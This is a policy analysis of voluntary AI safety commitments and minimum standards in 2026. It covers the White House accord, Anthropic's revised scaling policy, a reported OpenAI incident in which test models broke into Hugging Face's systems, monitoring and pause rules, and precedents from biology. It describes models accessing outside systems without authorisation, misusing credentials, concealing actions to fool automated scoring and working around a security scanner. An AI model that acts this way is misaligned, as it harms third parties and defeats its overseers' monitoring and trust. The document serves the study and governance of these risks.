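On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The other company signers were Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google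 and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

The accord followed a series of incidents in which models got out of their test environments. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

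Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four commitments, which the signers called "four layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
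2. **An internal team.** The team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time, and committed to them whether or not that happened.

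The first commitment covers training as well as deployment, so a company can't leave a model unmonitored for months just because the public has no access to it. By contrast, the state laws require a developer to publish a report only when it releases a model.

The phrase "as intended" weakens the second and third commitments. The company decides what it intends, so the auditor has the same limits as the ones in Illinois. If a company intends only to read a sample of its logs once a month, an auditor could truthfully report that its controls work as intended, even if the company discovers a break-in three weeks late. The promise to keep models from hacking comes closer to an outcome requirement, but the accord has no penalty for a company whose model hacks anyway.

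Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg came up with the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner a week earlier. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped gather support.

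The companies that signed differed in how much they had promised. In December 2025, Microsoft's framework had all nine of METR's elements, while Nvidia's lacked capability thresholds and conditions for halting release. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so these omissions may matter less than they would for OpenAI.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), it states no consequences for companies that ignore it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a stopgap, with Congress at an impasse and Trump opposed to federal legislation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Londono (2026) was more favourable in *The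 Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calling the accord in many ways a positive step that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord, or had promised to. For those companies, the accord may matter mainly because it would make a later failure to take those steps more embarrassing.

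### The December deadlines

The accord gave no dates, but Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, supplied them when it met the six companies on 3 December. In October, the force, chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

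The companies agreed to these deadlines:

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up a safety team of its own staff to watch over its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Finish its minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

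These promises are much easier to check than the original text. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a company without one will have missed the deadline. The last promise is weaker because the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting, so a company whose committee doesn't meet until March could still say that it had aimed for January. That wording comes from the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

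Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadlines remain voluntary and that the auditors have no date by which they must finish their work. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, it is not known whether a company that misses a deadline will face consequences.

Each company writes its own "minimum internal standards", so the six could end up with six different safety baselines. The companies promised to announce the roadmap, but only to have the standards "in place", so outsiders may not be able to compare them. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor is supposed to check. This could be useful if the auditor helps make the standards testable, but an auditor who helps write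 a standard may be reluctant to criticise it later.

With only six members, the companies could fix this by using their regular meetings to compare internal standards and adopt the strictest version of each as a common minimum. That would still leave out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Companies signed two more international statements within ten weeks of the accord. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. According to The Next Web, the Call includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk.

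On 4 December, King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, drew them up after the King met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. Under the ten principles, developers should make models "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep people in control of them. The foundation did not intend the principles to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

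It isn't clear who has promised to follow the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. In *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, Faisal (2026) reports that companies helped draw up the principles but that the document has no list of signatories.

| Pledge | Its most specific promise | Could an outsider catch a breach? |
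|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework, and stop if a model's risk exceeds its thresholds | Easily, if there is no framework; otherwise only with the test results |
| White House accord, with its December dates | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Yes, by asking who the auditor is |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Share alerts about serious incidents | Only if the incident becomes public some other way |
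| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Make models safe, honest and transparent by design | No, because there is no agreed test |

The easiest promises to check are about hiring people and publishing documents. Only the Seoul commitments require a company to stop because a model is too dangerous, and that promise would be the hardest for an outsider to check. The Paris Call would be stronger without the words "where appropriate", which let a company skip outside testing by saying it wasn't appropriate. The Dumfries principles are goals in the sense used here. They may influence what engineers and executives think is acceptable, but they can't settle a dispute about whether to release a particular model.

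### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the earliest of the safety frameworks. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to pause.

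Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest safeguards are in the second group. It also publishes a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models, and outsiders review some of the reports. In its announcement, Anthropic calls the roadmap items public goals, not hard commitments. The company has in effect replaced part of its baseline with a safety goal.

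Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, because they were not hard enough to rule out danger or realistic enough to prove it. Governments had been slow to act. Without government help, a single company probably could not meet the highest security requirements, which involve keeping model weights from the most capable states. Anthropic could have redefined the requirements to make them easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

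Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read an early draft and discussed it with *Time*. Painter welcomed the emphasis on public risk reports but saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. Painter warned that without a fixed threshold to set off an alarm, danger could rise gradually and no single moment would force the company to stop. According to *Time*, Anthropic still promises to delay development if its own leaders judge both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

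In the two-team race described earlier, a safety minimum that applied only to the leader let a less careful rival win, which supports Anthropic's argument about pausing alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful about one firm's restraint, but only if its commitment is convincing. A company that drops its promise when the race gets closer makes its next promise less convincing.

The old policy's clause on less careful competitors, mentioned earlier, made an exception for the case that worries Anthropic. Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause and relied on this exception. A defender of the change might reply that the exception would come too late, since a company that pauses first has lost its lead by the time a rival catches up.

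The difficulty of measuring risk doesn't clearly favour the change either, because Anthropic could have kept the burden of proof on itself. Anthropic's position is more persuasive as a case for common rules. Rugaber and colleagues report that Amodei has since become one of the most outspoken advocates of slowing down the whole industry, which at least fits the reasons the company gave in February.

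Under its earlier policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons assistance. A voluntary minimum can therefore change a company's behaviour when the required safeguards are affordable, but stopping development for an unknown period would cost far more.

### Whether a revisable pledge is a baseline

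A company that can rewrite its pledge at any time may still lose the trust of customers, employees and regulators by doing so. Suppose that loss of trust would cost a developer $200 million, and that a new model would earn $50 million a week. If keeping the pledge meant a three-week delay, the developer would lose only $150 million, so it would keep the pledge. A five-week delay would cost $250 million, so the developer would do better to revise the pledge and release the model. The pledge works like a $200 million fine, which the developer is more willing to pay when the model is more valuable. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, so the loss of trust would have to be very large to outweigh the gain from an important release.

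A developer with a finished model can change a threshold that has become inconvenient. Legislatures can change speed limits too, and those are still requirements rather than goals, but a driver who is late for work can't change the limit.

Companies should be able to revise their policies, since early thresholds may turn out to be badly chosen or too loose. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison had a procedure for updates, and some updates make a policy stricter. A good arrangement would let a company tighten its limits immediately but delay any loosening. For example, a looser limit might apply only to models whose training begins at least a year after the announcement. The company could then correct a bad rule, but not loosen it for a model it is about to release.

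California's SB 53 provides part of this protection. A large developer that makes an important change to its legally required framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law still lets the developer loosen a limit and then release the model. The publication rule did not apply to Anthropic's revision, because the company keeps a separate framework for complying with SB 53.

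A pledge can be a baseline for a particular model if the developer cannot loosen it before deciding whether to release that model. The White House accord has no such restriction, but the six companies could add one to the internal standards they have promised for 31 January. They could also require the independent board committee to approve any loosening, which would give the committee the power to block changes in addition to its duty to read reports.

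## Minimum safety inside laboratories: tests and unreleased models

Developers run a model many times before the public can use it. They train it, test it for dangerous abilities and often use it to work on the company's own code. A minimum safety standard that applies only at public release covers none of this, although the early stages can be riskier because developers sometimes remove safeguards. They do this for testing, since they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try.

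Company rules can have the same gap. Under the 2025 rules described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before deployment, but only a model at the next level, "Critical", also needed them during development. On a plain reading, a High model could stay in the research environment without those safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with Californian and European law, covers models deployed to outsiders, but covers models used internally only "in some cases".

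The hypothetical rule used earlier, "nobody runs a model before it passes test X", has a related gap. It exempts the test itself, so it sets no minimum safety standard for running the test.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test reached outside systems without authorisation, including those of Hugging Face. When it disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a safety minimum that applied only on release would not have covered it.

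OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report from OpenAI give the sequence of warnings and responses:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how much this mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
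| 5 July | A second alert led responders to a serious compromise of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the known weaknesses; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A third alert pointed to unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating |
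| 20 July | Investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face's break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July |

More alerts would not have fixed everything, because on 27 June the responders knew that the activity came from a hacking test, and the test still continued. That decision is easier to understand given that odd behaviour is normal in a hacking test, but for the same reason staff need a rule for when to stop. OpenAI had shown that it could stop other kinds of work. In July, it described how it had paused internal use of a different new model and rebuilt the safeguards after incidents that included the model working around a security scanner.

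OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because the company developed the newer system after learning what to look for, and someone would still have had to act on the alert.

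Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The main break-in ran from 11 to 13 July, so OpenAI took seven to nine days to connect it to its own test. It then told the public within about a day.

Most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from OpenAI. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days to produce *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the warning in May and the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own models' work. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent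 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the models.

One incident shows that a well-funded developer with a security team and a written safety framework can miss a serious breach for a week, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. If a company had run 1,000 independent tests and one had led to a breach, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The July tests don't meet that assumption of independence, because the agents were working together.

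Later disclosures make the incident look less isolated. Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). They occurred during training and testing and involved unreleased models, which in some cases hid errors or misused credentials, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. All these cases come from companies that looked for problems and published what they found, so a developer with no reported incidents may not have looked for any.

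### What OpenAI then required of its own research

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons, the incident and early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The 2025 rules already required safeguards during development at that level, so it isn't clear how much of the pause would have happened without the incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time the company had given it.

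The new rules cover tests and training as well as deployment. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Sol is a released model that also took part in the July incident. For Astra, OpenAI monitors every use with tools. Work that involves Astra or hacking must also meet the strictest security standard, and by mid-August many of those research jobs had yet to meet it.

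When the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that applied in June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

An hour could still pass before a pause, because OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue the alert. Agents can do a lot in that time. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about 290 an hour. By November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. Almost all of the remaining delay is in noticing a problem and deciding what to do. In one case, the company no longer needs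 a human to decide. It trains models offline, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now includes these measures in a longer list, with separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would be a process requirement for training. The same post treats a full safety case, of the kind common in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to work towards.

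OpenAI still enforces its own rules. Its Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decisions, and a board committee oversees them. An external auditor under the White House accord could check whether the 30-minute rule works as OpenAI intends, but could not stop the company from relaxing it.

### Four safeguards for automated AI research

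The danger inside a laboratory grows if AI agents do most of the research. In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) examines what a developer would need for that approval to be meaningful. The paper draws on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its contributors come from Chinese, American and other research organisations. It proposes four safeguards and two deadlines for implementing them.

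The first deadline is when AI agents automate most internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point where giving up the agents would hurt the laboratory's productivity more than dismissing half its software engineers and researchers. Two safeguards should be ready by then.

One minimum requirement is that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, even if agents do the work. The paper considers this essential to human oversight, because an agent with bad aims could falsify a safety experiment or plant harmful material in training data. Staff should not rely on AI to judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. Meeting this requirement takes human attention, which automation is supposed to save. If agents ran 1,000 experiments a day, 5% of them mattered for safety and each of those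 took a person half an hour to check, the laboratory would need 25 hours of review a day, or about three full-time reviewers. A large company could easily afford that, but more experiments would require more reviewers, and waiting for a person to understand a result before starting the next step can delay all the work that follows.

Developers should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run or researching weapons of mass destruction. Without this ability, they can't oversee what runs on their own machines. This safeguard is the closest to what failed at OpenAI. Its response plan calls for developers to restrict agents when they see suspicious activity and shut them down if necessary. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though this varies widely.

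The second deadline arrives when agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training and the help of only a handful of people with ordinary technical skill. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues say this point may never come.

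Developers should quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. The argument for treating this as a minimum is that officials can't prepare for a danger they don't know about, and in 2025 the American and British testing institutes examined models only before external release. Reporting takes a developer little staff time. Governments would have more work to do, because they may need continuous testing of internal models, people who can interpret the results and new legal powers to intervene.

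The remaining safeguard is security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers, dishonest employees and the models from taking critical AI software out of the company. Without it, a thief could keep improving a stolen model, and the developer's other precautions would no longer apply to the copy. Security at this level is by far the most expensive safeguard. Clymer and colleagues expect it to go well beyond existing practice and take years of concerted effort. The difficulty was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause.

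The paper warns that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A developer that started when it came out, in April 2025, would not finish before spring 2027. Yet the deadlines are "communication tools, not triggers for action", and they are not binding. To turn the list into a baseline, a regulator would need a trigger that an outsider can check. The first deadline would be a poor trigger because a company would have to dismiss half its engineers to test whether it had arrived, and no company will do that. It could also come too late, since the July incident happened during a hacking test and did not depend on how much of OpenAI's research was automated.

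### Internal use under SB 53 and the EU Code

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's binding framework to cover the security of unreleased model weights, as Kodama and Chen explain. But the developer's summaries of risk from internal use are normally due only every three months. About eight weeks passed between the first warning at OpenAI and the public disclosure, so a similar incident could begin and end between two summaries.

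The faster duty to report incidents might not have covered the July incident either. Nobody died, and the damage was not close to a billion dollars. The most relevant category of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls. SB 53 exempts behaviour in tests designed to bring out deception, but this test was designed to measure hacking, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply. Forlini reports that the agents concealed some of their actions, mainly to fool the test's automated scoring system. OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test is different from subverting its controls, but a regulator could reasonably disagree.

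European law has a wider gap for prototypes. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model that is never marketed may therefore stay outside the rules permanently, although the July incident could have fallen under them because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol. For the models it covers, the Code of Practice may require stricter security as development advances. Its advice to give testers versions with few safeguards makes sense for measuring danger, but encourages the kind of test that went wrong at OpenAI.

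According to Kodama and Chen's summary, neither text sets conditions for running such a test. A developer doesn't have to cut the model off from the internet, monitor it or name a person with the power to stop it. A model also doesn't have to pass any check before employees start using it. Reporting deadlines don't fill this gap because they only start when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI could have taken more than a week to notice the break-in and still met any of the deadlines.

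The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, might not require developers to report similar incidents. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on a federal order, but its reporting requirement would cover only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cite the July incident as an example of the danger, but that incident arose from a hacking test, which is structured testing and so could be exempt. A better exemption would cover only effects that stay inside the test environment.

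Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for more visibility into how companies use their own AI internally, in addition to tests before release (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI cites the incident as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards and urges governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

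### Whether strict rules slow down safety research

Some safety research needs dangerous tests. Developers can't tell how strong a model's safeguards have to be unless they can find out what it does without them. OpenAI's response shows that security measures can hold up such tests. The company said its new security standards had caused great cost and delay to frontier research, and the work it stopped included tests as well as training.

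Whether a safety rule would interfere with testing depends on which safeguards it requires. A filter that blocks hacking would ruin a hacking test, but monitoring the model or disconnecting it from the network mostly would not. Other safeguards are harder to classify. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. But those instructions might also change how hard the models try, so requiring them in every test could hide the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

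Monitoring still uses computing power, so at an overhead of 20%, a safety team with a fixed budget could run about 17% fewer tests (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83). OpenAI reduced the delay for safety teams by moving their work to the new secure environments first, and a regulator could ask other developers to do the same.

Requirements can also scale with the danger of the test, as biology laboratories use stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. A small model that answers questions without tools needs little protection, while one that writes and runs attack code needs a lot. OpenAI's monitoring rules already differ between Sol and Astra. Its vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, said the requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

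Developers run these tests because they don't yet know how dangerous the model is. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but the break-in came from somewhere else. A sliding scale that relies on the developer's judgement at the time can repeat that mistake. It would be safer to fix the levels in advance, start each new model at the level of the most capable model of similar size, and relax the rules only after the test results are in. The July prototype was comparable in scale to Sol, so under OpenAI's current rules it would have been monitored from the start.

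## Minimum standards in universities, conferences and funding

Since the 1970s, biologists in hundreds of laboratories with no common employer have used stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. Their rules for recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, are the closest precedent for a safety baseline in a research community spread across many institutions.

### The recombinant DNA rules

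Recombinant DNA research grew rapidly in 1973. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxin genes or antibiotic resistance, and splicing in DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes this as a call for an international moratorium. Researchers appear to have complied, although no law required them to.

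In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. Katja Grace's case study of the meeting describes a group, mostly scientists, who designed safety guidelines for their own field. They agreed that most of the work could restart if the containment matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments were too dangerous for any containment then available. An executive committee approved the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that May.

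The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued detailed Guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, which closely resemble today's biosafety levels 1 to 4:

| Level | What the laboratory does | Example from 1976: DNA put into *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Follows ordinary good practice on open benches | From bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* |
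| P2 | Limits access and contains splashes and droplets | From cold-blooded vertebrates |
| P3 | Keeps air flowing inward and works in safety cabinets | From birds and most mammals |
| P4 | Uses airlocks and sealed cabinets, and staff shower on leaving | From primates |

The Guidelines added biological containment, the use of bacteria too feeble to live outside the laboratory. The EK2 category required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the spliced DNA under natural conditions. This outcome requirement is, on its face, far stricter than the limits of 1 in 100,000 proposed for AI. Biologists could still test it, because a millilitre of culture can hold a billion bacteria. A laboratory could also use weaker bacteria to compensate for less strict physical containment. For example, primate DNA needed either P4 containment with an EK2 strain, or P3 containment with a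 strain that had passed further tests in animals.

Researchers proposed a containment level in their grant applications. A university committee checked that the laboratory could provide it, and NIH reviewers checked that the level was right. A university that broke the rules could lose its NIH money. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost several grants after using recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without the university's approval.

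All five parts of a baseline were therefore in place, and the requirements applied when an experiment started, not when it was published. From 1978, as evidence came in, the NIH relaxed many of the levels, gave the local committees more decisions and required them to include outsiders.

Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, take the first Guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves, despite later failures such as the 2014 incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But a government agency wrote those rules and backed them with its budget, so "self-regulation" describes them only loosely. The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence that the rules prevented harm, because the danger turned out to be much smaller than many people had feared. The case better supports the claim that a scattered profession will follow a burdensome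 minimum standard.

### The gap for private money, and the comparison with AI

The NIH's 1976 Guidelines on recombinant DNA research bound only those who took its money. Genentech, the first well-known company to use the technique, opened the same year. Bills in Congress to cover private laboratories failed, and in 1980 the NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme instead. Many companies said they would follow the rules, partly because a public controversy could have led to stricter ones.

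Two measures brought more research under the NIH Guidelines. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made them compulsory for everyone within its limits, including companies. In 1978 the NIH extended them to all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received its support for such work, regardless of who funded the particular project.

AI today has some things in common with biology in 1975. Researchers raised the alarm themselves, nobody can measure the risk well, and rivals are racing for the same discoveries. The differences mostly make a baseline harder to apply:

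| | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly government, through grants | Mostly companies, at the frontier |
| What reviewers know beforehand | The host and the source of the DNA | Often not what the model will be able to do |
| Containment | Special rooms and feeble bacteria | Isolated networks and monitoring, with no equivalent of a feeble strain once people have downloaded a model |
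| Cost of a pause | Delayed papers and careers | Delayed revenue as well |
| Who can do the work | People with a laboratory and training | For smaller models, almost anyone with a computer |

The first row matters most. Even if every research agency in the world adopted safety conditions, those conditions would not reach a company that trains a model with its own money, though they would reach the university groups that attack, modify and study models, and many of the people companies later hire. An equivalent of the 1978 extension would go a little further by requiring a university that accepts public money for AI research to apply the same minimum standards to projects funded by companies.

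### Why ethics boards miss most AI risks

American universities already have institutional review boards (IRBs), which must approve a study before researchers collect data from people. The system grew out of medical scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, and is meant to protect participants.

Most AI research has no human participants as review boards define them. A team that trains a model on hacking techniques is studying software, so many boards will decline to review the work. If the team pays 50 students to test whether the model makes them better hackers, the board will review consent, privacy and the students' welfare. It will not ask what happens when criminals get the model. Federal rules tell boards to leave aside whatever may happen in the long run when people put a study's findings to use, according to the website of Stanford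 University's *Ethics & Society Review*.

That exclusion has a sensible reason: almost any knowledge could eventually do harm, so a board that could veto a study for its distant consequences could veto nearly any study. But the exclusion also means that the only committee with the power to block a study cannot consider catastrophic misuse of AI.

### Stanford's review as a condition of funding

Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap, using funding as leverage, as the NIH does. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year. Researchers who applied to a large AI funding programme at the university had to add a statement about their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and say what they would do about those risks. Early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely, so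 the organisers made the requirement to address the risks explicit.

The programme first judged proposals on their merits and chose the ones it wanted to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel, drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology, then read each chosen proposal. They could approve it, ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend against funding. The programme released no money until the review ended, but it still made the final decision.

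The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. It asked one team building AI tutors how the system would avoid replacing teachers, and the team committed to designing it to assume a teacher is in the room.

Other commitments were weaker. A team working on sensors that detect stress at work had said little about how to stop oppressive employers from misusing them. After a meeting with the panel's chair, the team promised to explain the design's privacy protections in its papers, and the panel accepted this. As with AI companies' safety frameworks, the requirement was to have a plan, and how strict the plan was depended on negotiation.

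All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. In interviews with 16 researchers, however, only four could name a concrete change, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team considered rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six other researchers expected the review to shape their work later, five saw no effect, and one said the panel's advice concerned data that the team had already collected.

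These self-reports can't show how much the review reduced harm, or even how much it changed the research. Bernstein and colleagues had no measure of what researchers would have done without the review, and some applicants had chosen the programme because of it. The 95% confidence interval for the 58% runs from 37% to 77%. Researchers from only 23 of the 35 small projects replied, and if the review influenced none of the other 12, the overall share would be about 38%. Respondents may also have answered favourably because the committee controlled access to their grants. A funder could get better evidence by having outsiders compare each research plan before and after the review, without knowing which version came first.

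By November 2024, the scheme had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. Reviewers and applicants raised bias in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised while writing its statement that the same tool could help someone design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards than the team had offered. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the panel for more help, which led it to develop a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

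Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still requires a one-page statement and offers up to $75,000 per grant. That is enough to interest a professor, but one who dislikes the panel's advice can look for money elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues make this point in response to the worry that the review threatens academic freedom. It is a good response, but it also means that the review sets a minimum standard only for people who want this particular grant.

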